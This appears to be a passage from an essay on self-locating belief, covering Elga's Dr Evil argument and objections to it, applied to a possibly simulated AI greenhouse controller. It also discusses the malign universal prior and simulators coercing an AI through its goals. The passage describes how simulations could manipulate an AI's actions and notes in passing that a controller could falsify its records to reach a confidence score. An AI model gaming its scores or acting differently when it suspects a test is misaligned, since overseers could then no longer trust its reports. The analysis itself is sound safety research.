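The figure of 0.10 assumed that the controller should treat all ten places as equally likely. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga (2004) argues that rationality requires this. In Elga's example, Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from his fortress on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has built a duplicate of him in a replica of his fortress, and the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading the message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should think it 50% likely that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

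Under Elga's principle of indifference, two centred worlds deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and their marked individuals can't tell their situations apart. The principle doesn't imply that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body, because those possibilities usually belong to different worlds.

The argument for it uses a man called Al. Researchers put him to sleep, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Let *a* be the probability that Al should then give to being Al. Suppose he next learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His probability for heads should become

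0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*))

This equals 0.1 only if *a* is one half. To show that it should equal 0.1, Elga changes the story so that the coin decides who wakes. Al wakes if it lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows exactly what Al learned in the original version. Elga says waking gives him no information about the coin, since somebody was going to wake in this state however the coin landed. The probability of heads therefore stays at 0.1.

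Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) reply that this is circular. By the formula, if *a* were 0.8, whoever woke should give heads a probability of about 0.31, so waking would be evidence about the coin. Anyone who claims that waking is no evidence is already assuming that *a* is one half. Elga has a good argument against complete trust in memory, because a person who trusted it completely would wake up certain of heads however the coin had landed. But that argument rules out only *a* = 1, not 0.8.

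### Further objections to indifference

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, raises several other problems, including one about what counts as evidence. On some theories, when a person sees her hands, her evidence includes the fact that she has hands, while a duplicate in a vat lacks that evidence even if everything seems the same to both. The real Dr Evil might then have evidence that his duplicate lacks. This would not help a greenhouse controller much, because it has to calculate its probabilities from the readings it receives, which are the same in every copy.

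Another problem is that two situations can each be indistinguishable from a third but not from each other. Weatherson imagines 1,000 duplicates in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so the principle seems to give every cell the same probability, yet someone in a green cell can see that it isn't red. Weatherson suggests treating two situations as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. The problem hardly arises with digital sensors, because two readings are either identical or not.

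Indifference causes worse problems when there are infinitely many copies. Suppose Dr Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and wipes each one's memory every fifty years, forever. Each duplicate has her serial number on her left leg and the number of times her memory has been wiped on her right. If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 possible values of the right number would be no larger, and infinitely many would be larger. Indifference would therefore make her certain that the right number was larger. But if she learned that the right number was 68, the same reasoning would make her certain that the left number was larger. She knows beforehand that learning either number, whatever it is, would make her certain that the other is larger.

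Weatherson mainly objects that the principle turns ignorance into a precise probability. A roulette player has good reason to give every slot the same chance, but Dr Evil merely lacks a reason to favour either possibility. He could treat the two alike without giving each 0.5, for example by giving both the range from 0.2 to 0.8. New information can even make a precise probability vague. In Weatherson's example, Jane knows that Mack uses a die to choose which of six horses to back. She gives a roll of 2 a probability of one sixth, but has no idea how good the horses are. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that his horse won, which means he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability that he rolled a 2 then becomes as vague as her probability that horse 2 won.

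A wide range matters less when good checks are available. If the controller's probability of being real could be anything from 0.02 to 0.5, passing ten independent checks of the kind described above narrows the range to between 0.95 and 0.999. Checks that every copy passes do not narrow the range.

### Simulators who want something

On Elga's view, Dr Evil could have protected himself by creating hundreds of brains with experiences like his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With 100 such brains, plus the duplicate and the original, he would be 98% likely to be one of the brains, and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of its own brains, and he could respond with millions. Elga was uneasy that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race".

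A goal about "my region" exposes a controller to the same kind of pressure. Suppose a farmer who wants the water runs nine simulations that the controller can't distinguish from the real greenhouse. A simulated crop lives if the simulated valve stays shut and dies if it opens. In the real greenhouse, the crop survives with probability 0.95 if the controller draws 300 litres and 0.55 if the valve stays shut. The expected scores are:

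| Goal | Draw 300 litres | Keep the valve shut |
|---|---|---|
| The crop at 4 Mill Lane lives | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 |
| My crop lives | 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.955 |

With the second goal, the controller keeps the valve shut in all ten places, including the real one. Even a single simulation would be enough to keep it shut, because drawing water is better only if the probability of being real exceeds about 0.71. With the first goal, the simulations reduce both scores by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The farmer could still influence a controller with the first goal by acting on the real greenhouse, as the reservoir's manager did by simulating the controller before allotting water.

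A label supplied from outside helps identify the agent's region only if it excludes simulations, and designers may have to define that label by the inputs that reach the controller. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) considers an AI system whose goals refer to the causes of its inputs, such as "the programmers who press these keys". A distant superintelligence could simulate so many similar systems that it became the most probable cause of the keystrokes. The goals would then refer to the superintelligence instead of the programmers, much as a search for a block of data could find a copy instead of the original.

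The controller's probability of being real depends heavily on how likely the simulations are to exist. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a world with a billion simulations and 99% to a world with none. If it keeps those probabilities and applies indifference only within each world, it is at least 99% likely to be real, however many simulations the first world contains. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, weights each world by the number of places in it where the controller might be. Under that rule, the probability of being real falls to about one in ten million. Elga's principle doesn't decide between these rules because it applies only to places within one world.

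### The universal prior

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the vault example, found a similar danger in the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction also called the Solomonoff prior. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and favours shorter ones, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

Suppose an AI system uses this prior to predict what a camera will show. One program simulates our universe and reads off the camera's output. It needs some bits to describe the laws of physics and many more to locate the camera. Another program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have worked out that somebody will base an important decision on such a prediction. They reproduce the camera's data in a place that a short program can find, and at the critical moment they continue it in whatever way leads to the decision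 they prefer. If the second program is ten bits shorter than the first, it has 1,024 times the weight. Both programs fit everything the camera has shown, so past data can't distinguish between them.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many programs would contain beings with preferences and that these beings could influence the prior effectively. Describing a universe with simple laws takes very few bits, as the Game of Life shows. Critics dispute whether such programs would have most of the prior's weight.

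No program can compute the universal prior. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a program therefore can't use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense, so it is unclear how they could search for universes where somebody uses it. This is a serious gap in the argument about the exact prior. It is less reassuring for real systems, which could only use an approximation that a powerful enough simulator might be able to compute.

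*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considers a civilisation called Predictoria that bases its decisions on such predictions. Only some civilisations would choose to simulate Predictoria, but each could run so many simulations that the simulations together outweighed the real one. In that case, Predictoria should constantly expect its physics to break down, perhaps in different ways for different simulators. This suggests a partial test, since each uneventful day is evidence against simulators who intervene often, though not against one who waits for a single important decision.

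A designer could try to prevent the problem by building the system so that it doesn't think about aliens. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes this for the first advanced AI, since no known task for a limited system requires thinking about them. An agent that can't model alien minds can't respond to incentives they offer. But a capable system would naturally consider aliens when asking, for example, why humanity hasn't seen any, and the designers would have to block that line of thought without damaging the system's other reasoning.

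People have also considered using the same pressure for their own benefit, hoping that a hostile AI would spare humanity if it thought it might be in a simulation whose creators reward mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. Nate Soares has argued against relying on it. If it worked, it would also work for other simulators, including those with worse aims.

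### What designers can specify from outside

A designer with a complete description of a world can label every object by its place and time, even if the objects can't locate themselves. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, uses such labels to define what a physical object wants. The world is a set of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. A structure, str, is a pattern on a finite set of cells, and str@i means that the pattern exists at step i. The probability that it has utility function u comes from Bayes' theorem:

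P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. P(u) is how plausible u is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler functions.

For example, suppose three goals might explain a greenhouse controller:

| Possible goal | Starting probability | Chance of choosing this structure | Final probability |
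|---|---|---|---|
| The crop is alive | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| The sensor reads "moist" | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| Nothing matters | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Oesterheld measures the structure's welfare by averaging the utility functions, weighted by these final probabilities. The paper's ethical theory then adds up the welfare of every structure that ever exists. The method can't distinguish between two goals that would lead a chooser to the same structure with the same probability. Only the starting probabilities can make one of those goals more likely than the other, as with a controller whose checks every copy passes.

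The label i distinguishes identical structures that occupied the same cells at different times. Without it, they would have the same utility function over the whole history, and neither could want something for itself without wanting it equally for the other. Oesterheld considers scoring only the history from the moment a structure exists, which would let identical structures share a function but apply it to different periods. He objects that this leaves out cases where the past depends on a present choice, such as when somebody has already acted on a prediction of that choice.

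Nobody could apply the formula to a real greenhouse. It ranges over all possible utility functions, can't be computed even for simple simulated worlds, and would require information about every particle. Calculating P(str@i | u) also requires an agreed theory of rational choice. Oesterheld adds that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to rule out because the formula is so difficult to compute.

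In their December 2025 account of embedded agents, Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent as an automaton whose output and next internal state depend only on its present internal state and input. Two copies that start in the same state will therefore produce the same outputs for as long as they receive the same inputs, wherever they are, so neither can work out which copy it is by internal calculation alone.

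Designers can improve the evidence by giving the real greenhouse something simulators lack. An overseer might send the controller there a secret 20-bit code that a simulator could only guess. Receiving the right code would multiply the odds that the greenhouse is real by about a million, raising the probability from 0.10 to above 0.9999. This fails if the simulator can read the controller's memory, where the correct code must be stored for comparison, or can change the program so that it accepts any code.

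### How much certainty to require

A controller that must be certain where it is may never stop checking, and its checks may take it further and further from the greenhouse. A commenter on *Locality of goals* noted that even someone who only wanted to eat an ice cream could search everything within reach and still not rule out a magician's trick. The commenter concluded that how much certainty a system seeks is a safety question.

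Return to the ten greenhouses, and suppose that the nearest useful check is 10 metres away and each further one is twice as far as the last. Each check again doubles the odds of being real:

| Required probability of being real | Checks needed | Distance to the furthest |
|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 5 | 160 metres |
| 99% | 10 | 5.1 kilometres |
| 99.9% | 14 | 82 kilometres |
| 99.9999% | 24 | 84,000 kilometres |
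| 100% | No number is enough | No limit |

The crop is in the same greenhouse in every row, and only the required certainty changes. By the fourth row, the controller has to look more than six Earth diameters away. In the farmer example, however, drawing water becomes the better choice at about 71.4% certainty, so checks after the fifth wouldn't change the decision. Designers can set the threshold based on how sure the controller must be for its choice to be right, taking into account the resources each check uses and its side effects.

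A confidence threshold works better as a limit on checking than as part of the goal. A controller scored on reaching 99% confidence could raise its confidence by altering its own records. A rule against acting below 99% would also fail if every copy passed every available check, because the controller would stay at 10% and never water the crop. The designers need to specify what it should do when the checks run out. If its goal refers to the real greenhouse, regardless of where the controller is, it can act as though it is there, since what happens in the simulations doesn't affect the score. The same rule would help developers, because a system that always acts as though its situation is real will behave in a test as it would in use.
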